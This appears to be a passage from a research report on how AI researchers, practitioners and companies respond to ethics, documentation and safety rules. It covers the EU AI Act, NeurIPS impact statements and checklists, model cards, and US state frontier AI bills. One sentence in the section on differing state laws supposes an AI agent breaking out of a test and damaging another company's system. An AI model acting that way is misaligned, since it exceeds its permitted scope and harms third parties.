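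Researchers' trust also varies between institutions. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies or national militaries.

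If trust carries over to rules, these researchers should accept a requirement from a scientific body more readily than one from a company. A majority also thought that machine-learning institutions should review research before publication. The respondents would have to follow this practice themselves, so their support for it is better evidence about reactance than their views on what companies should do. But they supported only the idea of review, and had not yet dealt with the paperwork or delays it could cause. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and opinions of particular companies may have changed a great deal since.

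Like the statement on safeguards, expert surveys on company practices leave unclear whether respondents think the practices should be mandatory. GovAI's *New Survey* asked experts to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. It found broad agreement on many safety and governance practices, but experts could agree that companies should follow a practice whether or not they thought it should be required.

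The theory of crowding out requires people to have a motive of their own that a law could weaken, and these surveys suggest that many AI researchers have one. A strong majority of Zhang and colleagues' respondents wanted the field to prioritise safety research more. In a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing artificial general intelligence. None of the results described here shows whether a legal duty would weaken this motive.

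### What practitioners complain about under the AI Act

People who have to apply the AI Act at work can say more about what it is like to face a real rule. There are four main studies of them, all small:

- *Voices from the Frontline* reports interviews with 21 companies, held while the Act was still a proposal.
- Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025), in *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, interviewed seven practitioners in Germany in July and August 2024, around the time the Act entered into force.
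- McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in their core business.
- Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts, mainly in Germany, and then ran an online survey that closed in March 2026 with 15 respondents.

The Act's aim receives more support than criticism. The 21 companies had a positive opinion of it overall. Most of the German interviewees thought it sensible to regulate uses of AI according to their risk, and one said that "not every use case has to be reviewed or controlled in a similar way". Another was less enthusiastic and called the Act a "typical European approach to innovation". The practitioners' complaints are mostly about how the Act works in practice.

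| Subject of the complaint | Examples |
|---|---|
| Unclear wording or missing standards | Undefined terms such as "human-centric" (Lawo and colleagues); no AI-specific standards (11 of McCormack and colleagues' 15); confusion about the Act's effect (5 of the 15) |
| Workload and resources | Too few staff and too little information (*Voices from the Frontline*); no time alongside normal deliveries (Lai and colleagues); no tools for assessing AI systems (8 of McCormack and colleagues' 15) |
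| Scope | Rules too coarse for the variety of AI systems (*Voices from the Frontline*) |
| Overlap with other law | Data protection rules that make it hard to reuse customer data as evidence (Lai and colleagues) |

All four studies report uncertainty about what the Act requires, and at least three report shortages of time, staff or tools. Overlap between regulations is less prominent in these studies, but Lai and colleagues cite a separate study of 23 organisations that found that double regulation was a major obstacle, along with high costs and tight deadlines. Start-ups and smaller firms felt these problems most.

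Most of these complaints are about defects that could be fixed. A standards body can write the missing standard, and the Commission can explain what a term means. Rejection of the Act's purpose would be harder to address. Judged by whether their complaints could be fixed, the interviewees were mostly criticising the Act without resisting it.

But the researchers' questions probably skewed the count. Lawo and colleagues asked about implementing the Act, compliance and changes to daily work. Lai and colleagues wanted to know whether practitioners would use an AI tool that checks a project against the Act, so they asked about problems such a tool might solve. Someone answering 58 questions on governance, data and validation has many chances to mention a missing standard but few to argue that the law should not exist.

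In the online survey, 14 of the 15 respondents called the Act at least "rather important" for their organisation or projects. A company facing a large fine would consider the Act important even while opposing it, so these answers don't necessarily indicate approval. Respondents' main worries about non-compliance were legal liability (80%) and damage to their reputation (67%), which are reasons to comply whether or not they agree with the law.

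### Too little time, or too little skill

The complaints about workload are hard to judge. Almost half of the respondents (47%) spent less than ten hours a month, or no time, working out what the AI Act and similar laws required and checking that their projects complied. Some expected the effort to grow by half or more once the Act applied in full. An increase of half would take someone from ten hours a month to 15, or about two working days.

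Even two days may be too many for a team with no spare time. One respondent said the main challenge was finding the capacity to meet the Act's obligations under daily pressure to deliver. Industry interviewees said people often did this work on a best-effort basis, without a systematic process. This resembles the "compliance budget" found in studies of office security, which is the limited effort employees have for following rules. The practitioners seem to have put deliveries ahead of the legal work without disagreeing with its purpose.

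Skill may also affect how burdensome people find compliance. The survey included requirements engineers, whose job is to turn what a system must do into statements that others can test. They rated the burden of compliance at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 50 for people in other roles. Their training may make it easier to translate a vague legal duty into a list of checks. But the two groups had only 15 people in total, so two or three different answers could have changed the result, and Lai and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory.

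An older survey by Liebl and Klein, summarised by Lawo and colleagues, shows the same distinction between skill and willingness. Most practitioners thought they could manage record-keeping, human oversight and technical documentation. Yet fewer than a quarter considered most of the requirements straightforward, and they rated compliance as highly complex overall, especially for providers of high-risk systems. The companies in *Voices from the Frontline*, by contrast, found documentation a burden. Results from small samples of different firms can easily differ, so neither should determine which paperwork a regulator cuts.

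These opinions all date from before the Act's high-risk rules applied. In the German and British experiments on new restrictions, people objected most before a measure began. If that also holds for AI practitioners, they should have been most hostile around the time of the interviews, which makes their general support for the Act a little more impressive. But their support may also weaken once the rules apply, since interviewees who approve of human oversight in principle have not yet had to stop a product launch because of it.

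### Employees who think enforcement is too weak

Some practitioners wanted tougher enforcement against companies like their own. Five of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed thought fines were too low or ineffective, and the same number were confused about the Act. Ten complained that companies were not accountable enough. Participants said that companies often treat a fine as an acceptable business risk, and some thought that banning the offending activity would work better because it would hurt profits more.

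They also described how companies end up complying only minimally. Departments tried to leave AI compliance to each other, particularly the upkeep of documents, which they saw as a distraction from their real work. Bonuses often depended on obtaining a certificate, and because the process relied heavily on good faith, an employee could earn the bonus by doing the bare minimum or even by lying. Companies also paid their own auditors and could sometimes discuss the findings with them before the auditors wrote the official report.

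Some of this testimony concerns certification under an existing information security standard, not the AI Act. It is still relevant because companies may handle AI compliance through the same departments and the same kind of audit. It also offers an explanation for careless compliance other than anger at the government. An employee whose bonus depends on a certificate has a reason to cut corners whether a law, a customer or her own employer required the certificate.

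Staff did not always share their employers' priorities. A senior data analyst said that in sectors such as finance and insurance, staff gave senior leaders options that traded profit against bias, and the leaders chose mainly on financial grounds. Others had noticed bias but felt unable to act because they expected or had already met resistance from leadership. Staff in that position could cite a strict law to their managers.

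The study doesn't show how common such people are. McCormack and colleagues found participants through their own professional networks and invited them to talk about trustworthy AI. Someone who considers the subject a waste of time would probably have declined. The participants also described misconduct in general terms, so outsiders can't check whether it happened or how often.

### Threats to leave

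In Liebl and Klein's survey, half of the AI start-ups expected the Act to affect innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving it outside the EU.

The 16% figure is the clearest sign of possible resistance in these surveys because it concerns something a company would do. But considering a move is much easier than making one, which means finding new offices, persuading staff to come and perhaps losing customers. Founders also had a reason to mention leaving while legislators could still soften the law. A firm that did leave might do so because compliance cost too much for a business of its size, which would be a response to incentives rather than to a loss of freedom.

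There is more reason to doubt surveys in which a trade association asks its members whether regulation has delayed their products. The association usually lobbies on the same law, chooses the questions and decides which results to publish, and its members know how it will use the results. Such a survey can be honest, and delays are worth measuring, but the results should be treated as evidence from an interested party. Dated announcements of the same product in different countries would be more convincing, especially if the company gave its reason for the delay at the time and later launched the product with the changes the law required.

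### Who answered, and who is missing

Most people invited to the large surveys did not take part. Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers, 6.2% of those who received the email invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people, of whom 7.6% started the survey and 4,260 (4.3%) were included in the analysis.

A low response rate leaves a lot of room for error, though it does not by itself make a survey wrong. In Dreksler and colleagues' sample, 41% supported immediate regulation. If everyone who didn't take part opposed it, the true share among the researchers they reached would be about 3%, and if all of them supported it, about 96%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows that the precision of the 41% figure depends on assuming that respondents resemble those who didn't take part.

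The two teams reduced this problem in different ways. Dreksler and colleagues paid respondents the equivalent of $50 and told them only that the survey was about AI, so people with strong views on machine feelings had no special reason to take part. O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing, but drew their sample from a website for research papers that is popular with authors outside universities. The difference between two answers from the same sample is also more reliable than the level of either. If AI safety enthusiasts were more likely to reply, they would have raised support for both safeguards and regulation, but the gap between the two might have changed little.

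The practitioner studies have a stronger bias because they recruited participants through professional networks, direct approaches and online announcements. Lai and colleagues say that their respondents came disproportionately from organisations already interested in the AI Act and in AI tools. Companies that plan to ignore the law are unlikely to volunteer for an interview about complying with it. The general support for the Act's aims may therefore partly reflect who agreed to take part.

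These surveys and interviews provide little evidence about people at frontier developers. Only 94 of the researchers in the survey on subjective experience worked in industry, a category that could include a bank or a chip maker as well as an AI company. Each person saw half of the statements, so about 47 industry researchers would have rated any one statement. With so few people, the true share behind a reported 50% could easily be anything from 36% to 64%. Even fewer must have worked at frontier developers. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying the people who build frontier systems separately.

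The interviews are no more directly relevant. McCormack and colleagues interviewed no machine-learning engineers, although two of their participants worked for very large social media companies. Lawo and colleagues interviewed seven people, and the only AI engineer among them worked for a property firm with fewer than 20 employees. His employer might have to comply with the Act's rules on uses of AI, but it does not decide whether to release a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

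Staff at frontier developers may be more or less supportive of binding rules than the people in these samples. They know more about what the most capable models can do, which could make them more supportive. But they may also own shares in their employer, and Pew's results suggest that experts in industry trust companies more than academics do. A survey could settle some of this, but staff would have to believe that their managers would never see the answers, because the companies are small enough that a job title and a few demographic questions might identify a respondent.

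## What happened when ethics and documentation requirements reached AI research

AI researchers already have to meet some ethics and documentation requirements, and much of what they wrote in response is public. The best-documented case began in 2020, when the NeurIPS conference told authors to discuss how their work might affect society. Most of these requirements prescribe practices for researchers, not companies, but about 39% of the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2020 had at least one author from industry.

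### The broader-impact statement

NeurIPS asked researchers to include a section in each paper on its ethical aspects and future consequences, good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit, and reviewers could not reject a paper because of it alone. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that the requirement did not apply. The official instructions were only a few sentences long and linked to some unofficial advice.

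Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, warned that impact statements could turn out vague or biased. They also warned that researchers might find the statements burdensome or punitive and, in the worst case, turn against responsible research in general, which would look much like reactance.

Some researchers resented the broader impact statement. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 people, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. One called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." 56% disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement. But the survey circulated on social media and in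 research channels, where annoyed authors had the most reason to answer it. Many respondents also seemed to think the question of impact mattered and to doubt only whether they were the right people to answer it.

Most people who submitted a paper to NeurIPS spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than three-quarters believed it had no influence on whether their paper was accepted. They were nearly right, since only 13 of more than 9,400 submissions reached the conference's ethics advisers, who saw only papers with strong technical reviews. NeurIPS rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

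### What the authors wrote

According to figures from the programme chairs, about 9% of submissions arrived without a broader impact statement. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that accepted papers then had to include one. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examines the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. In 185 of them (10%), the researchers had effectively opted out, for instance by writing only "Not applicable". Half of the statements had 138 words or fewer.

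| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |
| All accepted papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 |

Opting out of the statement was most common in the fields where NeurIPS had allowed it, so it is poor evidence of defiance. Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though the conference had told them they didn't have to. The 122 papers written entirely by industry researchers had a slightly lower opt-out rate than purely academic ones (7% against 11%), but that is a small sample. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on its analysis of misuse, fairness and energy use.

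The length of a statement is a rough measure of effort and an even poorer measure of quality. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and found that some authors described only benefits, some declared that their work had no negative effects, and others discussed nothing beyond their own technical field. In 27 statements, authors wrote that theoretical work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In 30 others, authors acknowledged that their work was theoretical but still described possible consequences, including, in one case, how an abstract result could help in designing tools to protect people's private information.

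Resentment may explain some of the thin statements, but authors also had little idea what was expected of them. Almost 90% of the submitting authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey thought it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements, and 92% of respondents said examples would have helped most. NeurIPS had linked to one paper with a suitable statement. That statement was 191 words long, and the average statement was 169 words. Many authors may have written about as much as the example contained.

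### From statement to checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, by that year's programme chairs (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. On the new checklist, authors reported whether they had described their work's limitations, shared their code and data, and discussed possible negative effects on society. They had to complete it, but they could answer "no" without being rejected for it, and they did not have to explain their answers.

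Ashurst and colleagues think that hostility to the statement may have contributed to the change. If so, researchers' complaints helped weaken the requirement, though only in part. Authors no longer needed a separate section on social effects, and any discussion of them now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. But the checklist covered more subjects than the statement had, so researchers who disliked paperwork itself gained very little.

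The conference has since tightened the rules again. In 2022, NeurIPS still told authors that answering "no" was generally not a reason for rejection. According to the checklist template reproduced in *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on an unrelated subject, the conference will reject any paper without the checklist before review. It also asks authors to justify every answer in a sentence or two, even "not applicable", and publishes the final checklist with the paper. Both the justification and publication were optional in 2021.

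Authors can follow a documentation rule and still say very little. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics preprint from November, answers "no" to the NeurIPS checklist question about positive and negative effects, explaining that it briefly discusses a benefit and does not address any negative effects. The answer is honest and complies with the rule, though one paper can't show how common such answers are. Critics think the checklist format encourages them. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that a "long and tedious checklist" leads researchers to think of ethics statements as bureaucracy.

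### Careless answers

EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing, uses a similar checklist of 23 questions and published the answers for papers it accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed these answers in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*. In the main part of the conference, more than half of the authors did not report discussing the potential risks of their work. When authors had to explain a "no" answer, 45% wrote nothing or no more than ten words.

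Jinnath and Zhao treat those short explanations as inadequate, which is too strict. An author can explain in eight words that she used only public data. Jinnath and Zhao also say that authors who answered "no" to the question about risks claimed their work had none, but those authors said only that they didn't discuss any. The contradictions are harder to excuse. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors answered a general question with "no" or "not applicable" and then answered a follow-up question as if they had said "yes". The paper's abstract gives the share of contradictory checklists as only 6%, so the true figure is uncertain. These contradictions look like the result of haste, since someone who wanted to protest against the checklist probably wouldn't do it that way.

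Authors also have a reason to tick "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite Magnusson and colleagues, who studied 10,405 submissions and found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Better papers may deserve more "yes" answers, but Magnusson and colleagues also found that some authors gave the same answer to every question.

### Why reproducibility was easier

NeurIPS had introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019, a year before the impact statement. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes the checklist as part of a programme that also included a code submission policy and a challenge in which community members tried to reproduce published results. The conference encouraged authors to share their code but did not require it.

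Researchers appear to find this kind of request easier to meet. At EMNLP, authors answered "yes" far more often to questions about data and experiments than to the question about risks. They also answered "yes" much less often to questions about the people who labelled their data, but those low rates don't necessarily indicate neglect, because many papers involve no such people. According to Jinnath and Zhao's summary, Thomson and colleagues surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and again in 2024, and found that attitudes to reproducibility were slowly improving despite significant barriers.

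Part of the reason may be that a good paper describes its experiments anyway, so its author need only give a page reference on the checklist. Researchers also learn to write such descriptions in training, and others are more likely to use and cite work when its code is available. An author who describes how criminals might misuse her method gets no comparable benefit and may alarm a reviewer. Reproducibility would probably have been the easier request even if NeurIPS had demanded the code, so the contrast between the two kinds of question doesn't show that encouragement works better than compulsion.

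### When reviewers lose their leverage

Reviewers at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, can also flag individual papers for ethical concerns, and ICLR publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) used these reviews to follow 446 flagged papers that were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn, and later submitted elsewhere or posted publicly.

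In 217 cases the authors made no visible change in response to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed how they discussed it. Only 76 papers (17%) had new methods or procedures that dealt with it, such as removing identifying information, obtaining consent or adding a safety evaluation.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them once the paper had been rejected. The industrial plants likewise kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely. The authors' behavior fits weighing what they stood to gain or lose better than it fits reactance, since they gave way under pressure instead of resisting it.

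The 17% figure is less damning than it sounds. Usually only one of three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and some authors thought that reviewer was wrong. Authors had also finished most of their experiments by then, so meeting the objection could mean repeating months of work. The study doesn't compare ethical objections with technical ones, which authors may ignore just as often after a rejection. It also leaves out projects that were abandoned because of a flag.

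### Model cards and the AI Act

Outside conferences, many developers document their work in model cards, which describe a model's purpose, training and limitations. Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, lets model owners choose whether to write one. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found in September 2026 that about 2 million of the platform's 3 million models, or 66.4%, had a card. Demonstration apps, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, must have a card containing the app's settings, and 99.5% had one.

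Making the card compulsory evidently gets people to add one. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted every card, including any without useful content. Earlier research that they summarise found gaps in the contents. Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards and found that owners rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. Kapitsaki looked at 11,682 cards for popular datasets and found a section on bias and limitations in only 6.81%. As at EMNLP, people documented technical matters more readily than possible harm.

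Owners also seem to write documentation for an audience. Yang and colleagues found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets on the platform had documentation, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Many owners who left a card empty may have assumed that nobody would read it.

The AI Act requires some of these owners to document their models, and fines for failing to do so became possible about a month before Mojica-Hanke and colleagues collected their data. They searched more than 4.2 million cards, along with the platform's discussions and change records, for references to the Act. Only 1,394 cards (0.033%) mentioned it in a relevant way.

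About four-fifths of those cards contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners wrote that their model complied with the Act, and others that users in the EU were responsible for following it. They generally did not explain how anyone had complied, so their claims are almost impossible to check. Practitioners who complained in interviews that the Act's requirements were unclear might have had trouble writing anything better.

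### Resistance, ignorance or no duty at all

A card that doesn't mention the Act may belong to someone who rejects the law, someone who has never heard of it or someone it doesn't affect. The last group is probably very large, because the platform is full of small, specialised models and the duties that began in 2025 apply only to general-purpose ones. Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are also exempt from most of the documentation duties, but they still have to publish a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

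The share of covered models whose cards mention the Act depends heavily on how many models its duties cover. The Act appears on 1,012 model cards. If its duties covered 1% of the platform's 3 million models, at most about 3% of the covered models would have a card that mentions it. If they covered 0.1%, the figure could be as high as a third. A provider can also comply without naming the Act on Hugging Face, for instance by publishing the training summary on its own website.

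Open rejection was rare. Only nine cards included a claim that all or part of the Act did not apply. One owner argued that no authority yet existed that could certify the model. Another mistakenly attributed a computing-power threshold to the Act when it comes from non-binding guidelines, which looks more like confusion than resistance. In one discussion, the owners of the image generator Stable Diffusion wrote that they had retired two old versions partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. They described this as tidying up their range, though a critic of the law could call it a harm caused by regulation.

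Many people are trying to find out what the Act requires. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools meant to tell developers which duties apply to them. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, though some were presumably from lawyers and students. The study found that the tools often left out important duties, used vague language and repeated the law without recommending concrete steps. A developer who relied on one could wrongly believe that she had complied.

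To tell ignorance from resistance, researchers could select models that the Act plainly covers, check whether the required training summary exists, and write to the providers that lack one. A provider that didn't know about the duty would probably publish a summary after learning of it. One that still did nothing after a clear explanation and an offer of help would more likely be resisting.

### What made requirements easier to accept

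People generally mind a rule less if it leaves them some choice, as the experiment on sunscreen and protective clothing suggested. But the 2020 impact statement left authors almost complete freedom over its content, and they complained about the lack of guidance. Choosing between two clear options is easier than writing about an unfamiliar subject from scratch. The checklist gave authors specific questions and let them decide where in the paper to address each one, which matched their feedback. It may have made the task less annoying without making the answers more thoughtful.

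Help matters most when the task is outside people's training. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which nanoscientists applying for a grant had to list the risks of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, the applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who had considered wider effects had brought in specialists from other fields. Similarly, 84% of the NeurIPS authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey wrote the statement with their co-authors and no outside help. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a 2024 experiment in which NeurIPS offered authors an AI assistant for the checklist.

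Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review took a stricter approach by making ethical review a condition of funding. Participants still said they were willing to continue with it. This doesn't show that the review improved their research, and they had an obvious reason to speak well of a process that controlled their grants. But the review took place before the work began, when researchers could still easily change their plans, whereas the ICLR reviewers raised their concerns after most of the experiments were over.

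Who set the rule mattered less than one might expect. Researchers run NeurIPS, so its requirement came from peers, but some authors still mocked it. Universities' review boards, which must approve most research on human subjects, are much more like an outside authority. Scientists have long complained about the boards' bureaucracy and inconsistent decisions, yet Prunkl and colleagues report that, in various surveys, researchers generally regarded the boards as useful and necessary. These boards protect identifiable people from direct harm, whereas a NeurIPS author had to imagine what strangers might one day do with an algorithm. A requirement may need an agreed purpose whether it comes from peers or from a government.

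Some of these requirements carried a penalty, but usually only for leaving out the form. A NeurIPS paper can't be published without the checklist, but its author can normally answer "no" to the question about social effects without penalty. Almost everyone therefore submits the form, though many put little into it. Harsher penalties won't fix this unless somebody reads the answers. Where ethics sections were optional, far fewer authors wrote them. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) reports 480 ethics statements among 3,357 language-processing papers from 2022 (14%) and 1,100 among 4,691 from 2023 (23%), although its search could have missed statements with unusual headings. The statements became more common without being required, but they also became shorter on average.

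## How AI companies have responded to proposed and enacted safety laws

AI developers that dislike a bill can complain about it, as authors could about the NeurIPS impact statement, but they can also hire lobbyists and fund election campaigns. Since 2024, several American states have considered bills on the most capable AI models, and the large developers have taken public positions on most of these bills. These positions can be misleading, because a company may publicly support a bill while its trade association fights it.

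### From SB 1047 to Massachusetts

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

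A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a blog post by nomadsvagabonds that is critical of OpenAI, says an Assembly committee had already weakened the bill by raising the threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million and removing an audit requirement that would have started in 2030. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

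In 2026 legislators turned to outside checks on AI. Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly audit, a public safety plan and incident reports. On 9 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813, which sets up a process for recognising organisations qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. OpenAI's policy chief explains both bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

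The Massachusetts Senate went furthest, passing AI rules on 23 July as part of a large economic development bill (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI*, 2026). The committee's draft would only have created a commission to consider outside auditors, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. Ryan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the final Senate version would require independent reviews of each leading developer's models at least every 120 days. Reviewers would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

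The House had passed an earlier version of the wider bill, so the two chambers sent it to a conference committee (Revere Journal, *Sen. Edwards Votes in Favor of Economic Development Bill*, 2026). New rules let legislators take up such bills after the end of July (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026). The AI reviews had apparently not become law by late November, when Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of frontier AI rules, listed state laws in California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut but none in Massachusetts.

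| Bill | Whom it covers | What it requires, and how often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Safety plan, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk; yearly audit | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; a report on each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
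| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Similar to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | The largest developers | Safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk; yearly audit from 2028 | Civil penalties, but no private lawsuits |
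| SB 813 and AB 1405, California (signed 2026) | Organisations that assess or audit AI | Recognition of qualified assessors; registration and independence of auditors | Directed at auditors, not developers |
| Massachusetts Senate bill (not law by late November 2026) | Leading frontier developers | Outside risk review every 120 days; separate yearly compliance review | Civil action by the attorney general, in the committee's draft |

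The companies' positions changed from bill to bill:

| Bill | Support, and the reason given | Opposition or reservations, and the reason given |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic, after amendments: benefits probably outweighed costs | OpenAI: a matter for Congress, and a threat to innovation in California. Google and Meta also opposed it, and Meta feared for openly released models |
| SB 53 | Anthropic: an improvement on SB 1047 | OpenAI: California should avoid duplicating other frameworks. It later listed itself as a supporter |
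| RAISE Act | OpenAI and Anthropic, while both also wanted a federal law | Some technology investors: states should not each write their own rules |
| SB 315 | OpenAI: a model for other states. Anthropic: a baseline that matches what leading developers already do | Chamber of Progress, a trade group: untested auditors |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | OpenAI, on the day Newsom signed them: AI capabilities had jumped | OpenAI had not endorsed all of the bills it backed that day |
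| Massachusetts | Anthropic: the clearest and strongest bill in the country | OpenAI: delays to defensive security models, and confusion. Google also opposed it |

### How the Massachusetts reviews divided the industry

The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed Illinois's audit bill, but that Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI and Google about the Massachusetts bill. The two bills are especially useful to compare because both put outsiders inside the same few companies.

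An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer follows its own safety guidelines and makes the disclosures the law requires. Massachusetts would have had a similar yearly check, and about three times a year evaluators would also have judged for themselves how dangerous a model was, whatever the developer's guidelines said. Donnie Fowler, who runs state policy at OpenAI, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

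OpenAI warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that help defenders protect computer systems. Hackers would not have to wait for a review, so a delay could leave hospitals or power companies exposed for longer. The reviews would also take time from the few people who best understand a model's dangers. If a team spent three weeks on each review and did about three a year, it would lose about nine weeks a year.

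Outside evaluators create risks of their own because they need access to models and security details that criminals or foreign governments would like to steal. Lehane argues that federal policymakers are better placed to set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. In an article reposted by SoylentNews, Adam Kovacevich, who heads Chamber of Progress, similarly objected that the Illinois audits would expose sensitive systems to untested auditors under a regime that is "all liability and no standards". This is a reasonable complaint about both bills, since researchers still disagree about how to test for some dangerous capabilities.

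Supporters of the Massachusetts reviews can answer that a developer can easily pass an audit against its own guidelines if those guidelines promise little. The reviews also had to take place at regular intervals and couldn't halt development, so a developer could presumably have released a model between two of them. OpenAI's warning about delay is therefore more convincing as a point about staff time than as a claim that evaluators would hold up releases.

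### The objection to differing state laws

OpenAI made its general case against state rules in August 2025, while California was debating SB 53. OpenAI (2025) warned in a blog post that some of the roughly 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures could become a "patchwork" that slowed innovation without making anyone safer. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) said it had already committed to the EU's code of practice and to having a federal centre evaluate its models. It asked California to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, according to PYMNTS.

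Differing state laws can do harm during a real incident. If an AI agent broke out of a test and damaged another company's system, its developer might have to report to Illinois and New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, after checking whether the event met each state's definition of a serious incident. The security staff needed for those reports would also be trying to stop the agent. The studies of office security suggest that each extra requirement reduces the effort people put into the others, so a duplicate report could make the important one worse.

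State laws on chatbots already differ considerably. New York prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" behaviour towards children, while California requires developers to assess the risk to children and submit to an audit, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Several of New York's categories of unsafe behaviour are broad or undefined. A company that offers the same chatbot nationwide has to satisfy both laws.

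The argument is weaker for frontier safety laws because they have much in common. A developer could meet the shortest deadline and send nearly the same report to every state. OpenAI's proposal to California also went further than removing duplication. Nomadsvagabonds distinguishes harmonising two sets of rules from substituting one for the other. Letting a developer escape state duties by signing a code would be substitution, and the developer might be able to withdraw its signature later.

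Critics have a further reason for suspicion, because two attempts in 2025 to prevent a patchwork of state laws included no frontier safety law to replace them. In July, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports. Republican leaders then considered adding a ban on state AI regulation to a defence bill but dropped the idea in December, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025).

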